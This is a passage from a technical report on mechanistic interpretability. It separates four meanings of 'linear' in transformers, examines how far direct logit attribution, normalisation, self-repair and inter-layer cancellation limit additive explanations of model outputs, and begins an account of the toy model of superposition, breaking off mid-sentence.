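# Linear and Nonlinear Superposition in Neural Networks: When Adding Vectors Explains What a Model Does

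## What do "linear" and "superposition" mean in a neural network?

In superposition, a neural network stores several properties of an input along overlapping directions of one vector (a list of numbers). The idea is central to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its parts. Researchers in this field often describe a language model's internal state as a sum of vectors, such as one for "the text is in French" and another for "the text mentions cats". They then look for those vectors, measure them, or add more of one to see how the output changes. They usually call this description linear, but the word covers at least four claims, and the design of the models guarantees only one of them.

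### Vectors, dot products and ReLU

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. The network computes its output in steps called layers. For a given input, each layer has a list of numbers called its activation vector. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,000 numbers is likewise an arrow, with a length and a direction, in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

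Most of the arithmetic consists of dot products. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For example, (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. The dot product is zero when the vectors are perpendicular and large when they are long and point the same way, so it measures how much of one vector lies along another.

A function g is linear if it meets two conditions. Additivity requires that g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), and scaling requires that g(cx) = c·g(x) for every number c. Taking the dot product with a fixed vector meets both. (Adding a constant afterwards strictly breaks both, but interpretability researchers still call a weighted sum plus a constant linear, and nothing below turns on the difference.)

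Stacking linear functions produces another linear function, so designers put a nonlinear function between them. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is a unit with a threshold at 1. Two inputs of 1 each give 0 separately, but their sum, 2, gives 1, so additivity fails. Scaling fails too, because doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1 instead of doubling it. The extra 1 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not account for.

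### What a transformer adds up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each vector starts as an embedding looked up in a table, then passes through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. An attention head brings in information from other positions by computing a weight for each of those tokens and taking the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It maps the vector linearly to a wide row of neurons, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and maps the result linearly back to the original size.

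Neither kind of component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), the residual stream after layer $l$ is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l,$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_l$ that of the MLP layer. Applying the formula again and again down to the first layer leaves the embedding plus everything that every component has added. Textbooks often describe attention differently, as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same sum.

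After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Most transformers also normalise the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each component takes it as input and again before computing the logits. Doubling a vector therefore leaves the normalised vector unchanged, which violates scaling.

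### Four claims under one word

With these parts in place, the four claims are:

1. The sum of contributions: the residual stream equals the total of what the components added to it.
2. The linear representation hypothesis: an activation vector is approximately a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each scaled by that feature's value.
3. Linear readout: a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, recovers a feature's value.
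4. Additive response: adding two vectors to an activation changes the output by the sum of the changes that each would cause alone.

In a standard transformer, the state is a sum of the components' contributions by construction, so no experiment could refute this. Some recent designs, however, make the sum depend on the input in a further way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual streams that it mixes before every layer, using weights that depend on the input. For any one input the state is still an exact sum, but each component's output is scaled by a factor that changes from input to input. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that frontier language models have adopted designs of this family. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a related design in which each layer takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs. Most interpretability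 techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "the text is in French". Write $f_i(x)$ for the value of feature $i$ on input $x$, and $w_i$ for its feature direction, the vector that the feature contributes when its value is 1. The hypothesis is then

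$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector and $d$ the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its activation would be a sum of a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for events in England, one for decisive victories and a few more, out of a list far longer than the vector itself.

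Under this hypothesis, only the step from features to activations is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularized the hypothesis, describes the features themselves as "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input". A network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to detect that a text is sarcastic, but the hypothesis concerns only how it stores the result. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah restated the linear part as two conditions, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". These are the additivity and scaling from the ReLU example, applied to features.

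Without some restriction on what counts as a feature, the formula fits any vector, because every vector is the sum of the coordinate axes multiplied by its own entries, and those entries could be called "features". Peng and colleagues therefore require sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input, and directions that keep different sparse combinations distinguishable. They prove that if the inputs also include a rich enough variety of feature combinations, the list of features is nearly determined, in that any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

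The choice of features also decides whether the hypothesis looks true. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The experimenters trained probes, which are readouts that a researcher fits to labelled activations. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. When the experimenters asked for "my stone or your stone" instead, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99%. The model was the same and so was the board, and only the researchers' description of the feature had changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the feature and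 dataset. That seems right, and it also means that a success on one feature does little for the next. (Whether the hypothesis should cover all features or only some is a further dispute.)

The sum of contributions does not by itself make the hypothesis likely. Its terms are whatever vectors the heads and MLP layers produce, and an MLP layer may produce a vector in a new direction for every input. Adding such vectors does not make the total a combination of fixed directions that each represent one concept. The hypothesis can also hold where there is no residual stream. For example, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, and found that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses.

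### Reading a feature back out

The total alone does not tell you which terms were added, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. This problem is severe in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already added their output to the stream. Adding contributions together therefore does not guarantee that a linear function can recover each one.

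Perhaps more surprisingly, the linear representation hypothesis cannot guarantee it either. Suppose the hypothesis holds exactly, and take the dot product of the activation with some readout vector $v$ in order to recover feature $i$:

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with $v$.

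Sometimes a good choice of $v$ removes the interference. Let $w_1$ = (1, 0) and $w_2$ = (0.6, 0.8). Reading feature 1 along its own direction gives $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$, which includes interference from feature 2. Reading it with $v$ = (1, −0.75) gives exactly $f_1$, because $v \cdot w_2$ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that the readout vector needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. The feature directions need not be perpendicular to one another.

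That trick fails when a single number has to hold two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The activation is exactly a sum of feature directions (+1 and −1), so the hypothesis holds perfectly. ReLU(h) recovers $f_1$ and ReLU(−h) recovers $f_2$, except when both features are present and cancel to 0. A readout's score is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that it recovers, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. The ReLU readout scores $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.99 when each feature appears on one input in a hundred. The best linear readout scores 0.5 however rare the features are, because half of the variation in $h$ always comes from the other feature.

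So a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. The two claims therefore need separate names, which they have often lacked. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", and Garg and colleagues cite that passage as an example of treating the two as equivalent. Olah was more careful in 2024, when he raised approximate linear readability as a possible third condition and left open whether it belongs in the definition.

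### Changing the activation

Most people have additive response in mind when they expect linearity to be useful, since it would let a researcher predict the effect of an edit. The sum of contributions does not imply additive response, though this is the claim it most easily seems to imply. A transformer whose residual stream is a single number, r, is a counterexample. Its only layer adds ReLU(r − 1) to the stream, so the output is r + ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 when r = 0. From that starting point, two edits that each add 1 to the stream would each raise the output to 1 if made alone, but making both raises it to 2 + 1 = 3, not 2. The output is always exactly the sum of what the stream carried and what the layer contributed, but the layer contributes 0 after either edit alone and 1 after both.

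John Hewitt makes the general version of this argument in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A vector added at one layer stays in the sum, but it also changes the input to every later component. Those components process the changed input through normalisation and the nonlinearity in the MLP layers, and attention also draws on other positions. The resulting change is generally not the added vector or any simple function of it. Hewitt also observes that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in its layers' outputs too, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others, so this kind of linearity cannot be very useful.

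That last point goes a little far. Elhage and colleagues, who wrote of the stream's "deeply linear structure", use that structure to measure how strongly a later layer picks up what an earlier one added, by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. But this describes connections between components, and Hewitt is right that it doesn't guarantee how behaviour will change after an edit. Hewitt grants that adding vectors often works in practice, and asks that each method be justified by its results rather than by the architecture.

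Even if the linear representation hypothesis is true, a network's response need not be additive. Two features with perpendicular directions can still feed the same thresholded neuron, which may fire only when both are present.

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch separates three senses of "linear": parallel differences between word pairs (king minus queen, man minus woman), prediction of a concept by a linear probe, and vectors that change one attribute of the output when added to the model's state. Veitch explains that these have no obvious connection, but that they provably coincide under softmax with a suitable redefinition of the dot product. Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, just before the logits. In the middle of a model, whether the three agree has to be tested by experiment.

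### Which superposition?

"Superposition" also has several meanings. In physics, the superposition principle says that the response to two stimuli together equals the sum of the separate responses. For a neural network, this is additive response, which ReLU breaks. Arora and colleagues wrote that word senses "reside in linear superposition", meaning a sum of meaning vectors. Others use the word for the sum of contributions to the residual stream. *Attention as Binding* (2025) has a passage headed "Residual streams as superposition", and the personal site *transformer circuits blog* calls the stream "a linear superposition of prior contributions". Elhage and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an effect they demonstrated in small artificial networks.

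*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable definitions. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some readout still recovers each of them to a stated accuracy. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout can reach that accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout can. The paper also uses "linear superposition" more narrowly, for a regime in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another. From here on, this report uses "linear superposition" for overlapping features that a linear readout can recover, and "sum of contributions" for the exact decomposition of the residual stream.

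By these definitions, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are in linear superposition, even though there are only two features in two dimensions. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, the two features in $h = f_1 - f_2$ are in non-linear superposition when the required $R^2$ is 0.9, but count as linear when it is 0.5.

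## How much of a transformer's output does the sum of its layers' contributions explain?

When a model runs on a single input, the sum of contributions fully explains every logit, as long as the final normalisation is treated as a fixed number. The sum is much less useful for predicting what the model would do with a component missing or on a different input, which is mostly what researchers want to know. When they call an attention head responsible for a prediction, they usually mean that the prediction would change without it, and the size of the head's contribution can be a very poor indicator of whether it would.

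### Splitting a logit into credits

Let $e$ be the embedding at the last token position, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the outputs that the heads and MLP layers add there. The final vector is $r = e + c_1 + \dots + c_n$. Let $u_y$ be the output direction of token $y$, the fixed vector whose dot product with $r$ gives that token's logit. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment,

$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot r = u_y \cdot e + \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_y \cdot c_k.$$

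Direct logit attribution treats each term $u_y \cdot c_k$ as component $k$'s contribution to the logit for $y$. To explain why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", researchers replace $u_y$ with the difference between the two names' output directions, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist introduced an older technique, the logit lens, which applies the output directions to the running total after each layer to show how the prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues preferred to work with the separate terms in their 2021 framework paper, since the total is only their sum.

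An attention head's contribution splits further into one part per token position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over those positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to measure how much of a logit comes from each of two spans of the prompt.

### Path expansion

Elhage and colleagues carried the splitting all the way back to the input tokens, in small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. If you record each head's weights over positions on one run and hold them at those values on a second, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, because the rest of what a head does is linear. With one layer, the logits at position $i$ are

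$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j,$$

where $t_j$ marks which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding table, $W^h_{OV}$ is the linear map of head $h$, $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives position $j$, and $W_U$ holds all the output directions. Each term is a path from a token to the logits.

The first path skips the heads, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). The others run through one head each, and Elhage and colleagues could read which tokens each head promotes from the multiplied-out matrices. They also found mistakes there that look senseless from outside the model but that the additive picture explains. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because separate matrices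 determine where the head attends and what it promotes.

A second layer adds paths through two heads in a row. With 12 heads per layer, there are 169 paths: 1 that skips every head, 24 through one head, and 144 through two. To test whether the two-head paths mattered, Elhage and colleagues saved the attention weights from a normal run. They then reran the model with those weights fixed, feeding in head outputs from the previous run so that only paths up to a chosen length contributed to the output. In their two-layer model, the two-head paths made little difference to the loss (the model's average prediction error).

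But forcing the attention weights hides a head's effect on where later heads attend. The same model contained induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They rely entirely on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, and that head's output helps determine where they attend. So the first-layer head can receive almost no credit for the copied token, even though the copying depends on it.

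MLP layers are also hard to decompose because they apply a nonlinear function to a sum, and the result doesn't split into one piece per term. These layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues expected their method to cover only a small part of a large language model.

### Normalisation changes the credits

Transformers commonly normalise the final vector with RMSNorm or LayerNorm before computing the logits. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm does the same after subtracting their mean. As Stefan Heimersheim explained in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the subtraction and the learned constants can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division cannot, because the divisor depends on the input.

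The usual remedy is to freeze the scale at its value on the run being analyzed. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) derives that, with RMSNorm's denominator held constant, any additive split of the vector gives an additive split of the readout, so the credits again sum to the logit.

Freezing the normalisation scale leaves out each component's effect on that scale. For example, suppose normalisation only divides a vector by its length, two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the output direction is (1, 0). The total is (3, 4), with length 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the logit is 0.6. With the scale frozen at 5, the components' credits are 0.6 and 0. Removing the second component leaves a total of (3, 0), with length 3, so the logit rises by 0.4 to 1.0, even though that component's credit was 0.

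Gradients give another answer. The gradient lists the slope of the logit with respect to each entry of the vector, here (0.128, −0.096). A common way to assign credit is to multiply the gradient by the contribution.

| Contribution | Credit with frozen scale | Gradient times contribution | Fall in logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

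Only the frozen credits add up to the logit. The gradient credits sum to zero because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalised vector. The removal effects sum to 0.2, which differs from the logit because removing one contribution changes the vector's length and so rescales the others.

*READ* (2026) measured this problem in a video model, where 32–44% of the output direction lay along the residual stream, and the logit is insensitive to that part. A single gradient taken at the end point does not fix the problem, because it is inaccurate over changes as large as those the blocks make. A typical block (one layer's worth of components) moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the gradient over the path along which each block's output accumulates.

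The best measurement for language models comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which calculated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. It did this by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the normalisation. Across 1,000 text sequences, credits calculated with the normalisation scale held fixed missed this effect by 49% of its average size (95% confidence interval 30–66%), a large error for the step that researchers most often treat as a technicality.

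Baroni and colleagues also removed the source of the error. They replaced the division in each normalisation block with division by a constant, one block at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the smallest model's loss was 3.08, against 3.01 for a control with the same extra training and normalisation intact. The largest model's loss was 2.51, against 2.48 for its control. In the altered version of GPT-2 Small, the attribution error was exactly zero, as it must be mathematically.

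The altered models are imperfect stand-ins for the originals, however. On an unfiltered text collection, the largest one had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, because a handful of sequences produced enormous errors. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). The altered models were also overconfident, and Baroni and colleagues traced part of this to three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount, which softmax ignores. They are a real example of the (0, 4) component, since they do almost nothing directly to favor one token over another and affect the output through LayerNorm's scale. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the original model's loss but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm.

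Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a researcher swapped one activation for another and let the rest of the model recompute. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with real swaps on 480 prompts and found that they were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, which many researchers had suspected of causing the errors. The remaining error probably comes from the nonlinearities in attention and the MLP layers.

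### When later components respond

A component's direct effect on a logit excludes any changes it causes in later components' outputs. Its total effect includes them, and researchers measure it by replacing the component's output, letting everything downstream recompute, and recording the change in the logit. In this procedure, called ablation, the substitute may be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on unrelated text (resample ablation).

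Direct credit misses any component that acts only through others, like the previous-token head above. It also overstates the importance of late layers, whose outputs tend to lie closer to the output directions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the later half of one model's layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the later half's 16 highest-ranked units (single neurons or their counterparts in attention) changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%.

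Tracing credit backwards through the layers helps only partly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does so, and compares its ranking of 1,024 heads with exact activation swaps. The rank correlation was 0.39. (About 900 of the heads had a negligible effect, so much of the disagreement concerns the order of heads that hardly matter.)

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's top answer, then measured the total effect by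 replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

In the illustrative runs in "The Hydra Effect", removing one attention layer led a later one to contribute more to the same answer. The effect is named after the monster that regrows its heads. Some late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's score, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout could not have caused this.

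McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how a component can have a large direct credit and no total effect. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the output of one component, normally 2, and $f$ is the output of a later one. If the later component erases $x$, then $f = -x$, and $y$ is 0 with or without $x$. If the later component is a backup, $f$ is 0 when $x$ has its normal value and 2 when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is 2 either way. In both cases $x$ has a direct credit of 2, but removing it doesn't change $y$.

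### How much of self-repair is a response?

McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

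They found self-repair in several model families, usually incomplete and very noisy. The same head might be fully compensated on one token and barely at all on the next. On some tokens the logit even rose when they removed a head with a positive direct effect. (The term "self-repair" suggests a purpose, which the evidence doesn't support.)

Some of it comes from the normalisation, with no response from any later head or MLP layer. If $S$ is the scale before the ablation, $S'$ the scale after it and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect, then

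$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

In the earlier example, removing (0, 4) reduces the scale from $S$ = 5 to $S'$ = 3 and gives $\Delta D$ = 0, so the logit changes by (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.4, as before. In real models, removing a head often shortens the final vector, so normalisation amplifies what remains. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its greatest direct effect, the scale shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values to compute it.

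They traced another part to individual neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect. Many of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the head was removed. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. This counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair, although the neuron computes the same function with or without the head.

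*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) turns this into a general account of compensation. It proposes that a later direction already opposes an earlier one with a fixed strength in the intact model, and that deleting the earlier one removes this opposition. Zero, mean and resample ablations then differ only in how far they reduce the earlier contribution. The paper tests this in four instruction-tuned models and in GPT-2 Small. If the account is right, much of self-repair is weaker evidence against the linear view than it first appears. A later component that always adds −0.7 times an earlier contribution responds linearly to it. Direct logit attribution gets the total effect wrong because it ignores that path, and a sum that included the path would get it right. However, no fixed multiple describes a backup component that stays inactive until another component fails.

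Both kinds may exist side by side. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of tokens that earlier components are already promoting, weakened until they barely opposed those tokens, which fits the release account. The net contribution of backup heads grew. A second test kept the retrieval heads but removed their direct contribution from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads weakened again, but the backup heads did not respond. The backup heads must therefore depend on the retrieval heads indirectly, and whether that indirect route has a fixed strength remains open.

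Removing components one at a time from an intact model also fails to identify backups, because removing a dormant backup has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects grow. This growth is an interaction as defined earlier, since the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. On a standard task in which GPT-2 Small must work out which of two named people receives something, the method recovered the backup heads documented in earlier research. It also found backup components in eight other models.

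Rushing and Nanda see little practical harm in partial compensation, because a few components matter far more than the rest and compensation seldom changes which ones a researcher would pick out. Their argument is reasonable for listing the main parts of a mechanism, but less so for predicting the size of a change or for using one ablation to show that a component is irrelevant.

### When later components erase earlier ones

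A contribution stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They called this "memory management" and speculated that it frees up space for new information.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer transformer in which later heads erase most of an earlier head's output. The paper measures how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$ by the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 when all of $b$ is present and 0 when none is. For the output of one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through two layers and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer added vectors that opposed this output, and together they removed about 91%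 of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads taking that output as input.

Direct logit attribution is misleading here. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method gives the first-layer head substantial credit for raising "bottom" relative to "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit hardly changed across 300 random substitutions, so the head evidently wasn't using the cupboard sentence. Its output happens to lie along the direction for "bottom", and the heads that erase this output receive an opposite credit that largely offsets it. Across random samples of text, the two credits had a correlation of −0.70.

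Janiak and colleagues noted that their result came from one head in one small model. In a much broader study, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of layers during ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens, without removing any components. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two contributions with that similarity are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

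Two layers' contributions might oppose each other because one layer responds to the other, or because both depend on something earlier. To distinguish these explanations, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and double its normal size and recorded the next layer's output. The opposition strengthened or weakened roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed along the missing vector, which resembles self-repair.

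Patrawala and colleagues then used the next layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the slope of each output entry with respect to each input entry, to find which parts of a contribution that layer reverses. Along some directions, adding a small vector to the input changes the layer's output by $\lambda$ times that vector, so $1 + \lambda$ times the vector remains in the stream. Among the 50 directions that carried the most of the preceding contribution, the values of $\lambda$ clustered near −1, which means complete cancellation, and near 0.5, which means reinforcement. These directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so it is less clear what happens to the rest. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the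 candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

Neighbouring layers did not oppose each other in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers developed much of direct logit attribution on GPT-2, the only model family from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. Credits computed in GPT-2 may therefore look more trustworthy than they would in a Llama or Qwen model, where the next layer may cancel part of what a component adds.

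### Linear maps that are exact at one input

Path expansion made the logits linear in the tokens by freezing the attention weights. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the same trick to every nonlinearity in modern language models. The normalisation scales and attention weights keep the values they have on one input. So does one factor in each MLP activation, since functions such as Swish, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, are a product of the input and a nonlinear term. What remains is one matrix $J_i$ per input token, and

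$$y^* = \sum_i J_i(x^*)\, x_i^*,$$

where $x_i^*$ are the token embeddings and $y^*$ is the model's final vector. The equation reproduces the model's real output with a relative error of about one in a million. It works for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other families, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

The matrices are also simple, in that a few directions account for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". This seems to be a useful summary of one computation.

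The exact match is very weak evidence that a language model is linear, because for any function and any non-zero input, some matrix turns that input into the right output. Take squaring, written as $x \cdot x$, and freeze the first factor at 3. The resulting map, "multiply by 3", is exact at $x$ = 3, but at $x$ = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Even moving from 3 to 3.1 raises the true output by 0.61 and the map's output by only 0.3, because the map keeps the first factor at 3 when it should also rise to 3.1. In a transformer, the frozen quantities include where each head attends and how much of its input each neuron passes on, and a new prompt changes all of them. Golden says that the matrices differ for every input sequence and that a short distance away they would be "extremely different". Golden adds that this may matter less for language models, whose inputs are always whole tokens. But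 because the inputs are whole tokens, even the nearest different prompt is some distance away.

An ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, by contrast predicts the effect of small enough changes correctly but does not reproduce the output itself. The evidence is mixed on how well a Jacobian computed at one input applies to another. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the Jacobians of individual layers on different inputs and found that a few directions dominated each one, with strengths that followed nearly the same profile every time. However, the directions themselves can still differ, and a mismatch within one layer can grow over later layers. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) compared the exact Jacobian at each activation with an average over many activations in Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. It notes that the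 exact Jacobian depends on the surrounding text as well as on the weights, and suggests that this context acts as noise when a researcher uses the Jacobian to decode an activation.

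## How can more features than dimensions share one vector?

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a vector with $m$ entries can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular feature directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which causes interference between features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network does better with overlapping directions than with fewer features. In their model, this happens when features are rarely active together and a nonlinear function reduces the interference.

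### The toy model

The toy model skips the question of how a network detects features. Its input is already a list of $d$ feature values, which Elhage and colleagues think of as the neurons of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. Each value is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a higher $S$ means sparser features. The model has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m < d$, and then rebuild it:

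$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in the first step. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each feature direction, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each result before the ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

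Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$. This is the sum of the feature's own signal, $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i$, and interference of $(w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$ from every other feature $j$.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

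### Why the ReLU matters

If you remove the ReLU, none of this happens. Suppose the features are independent and equally variable. The bias can correct for their averages, and the expected loss is then proportional to

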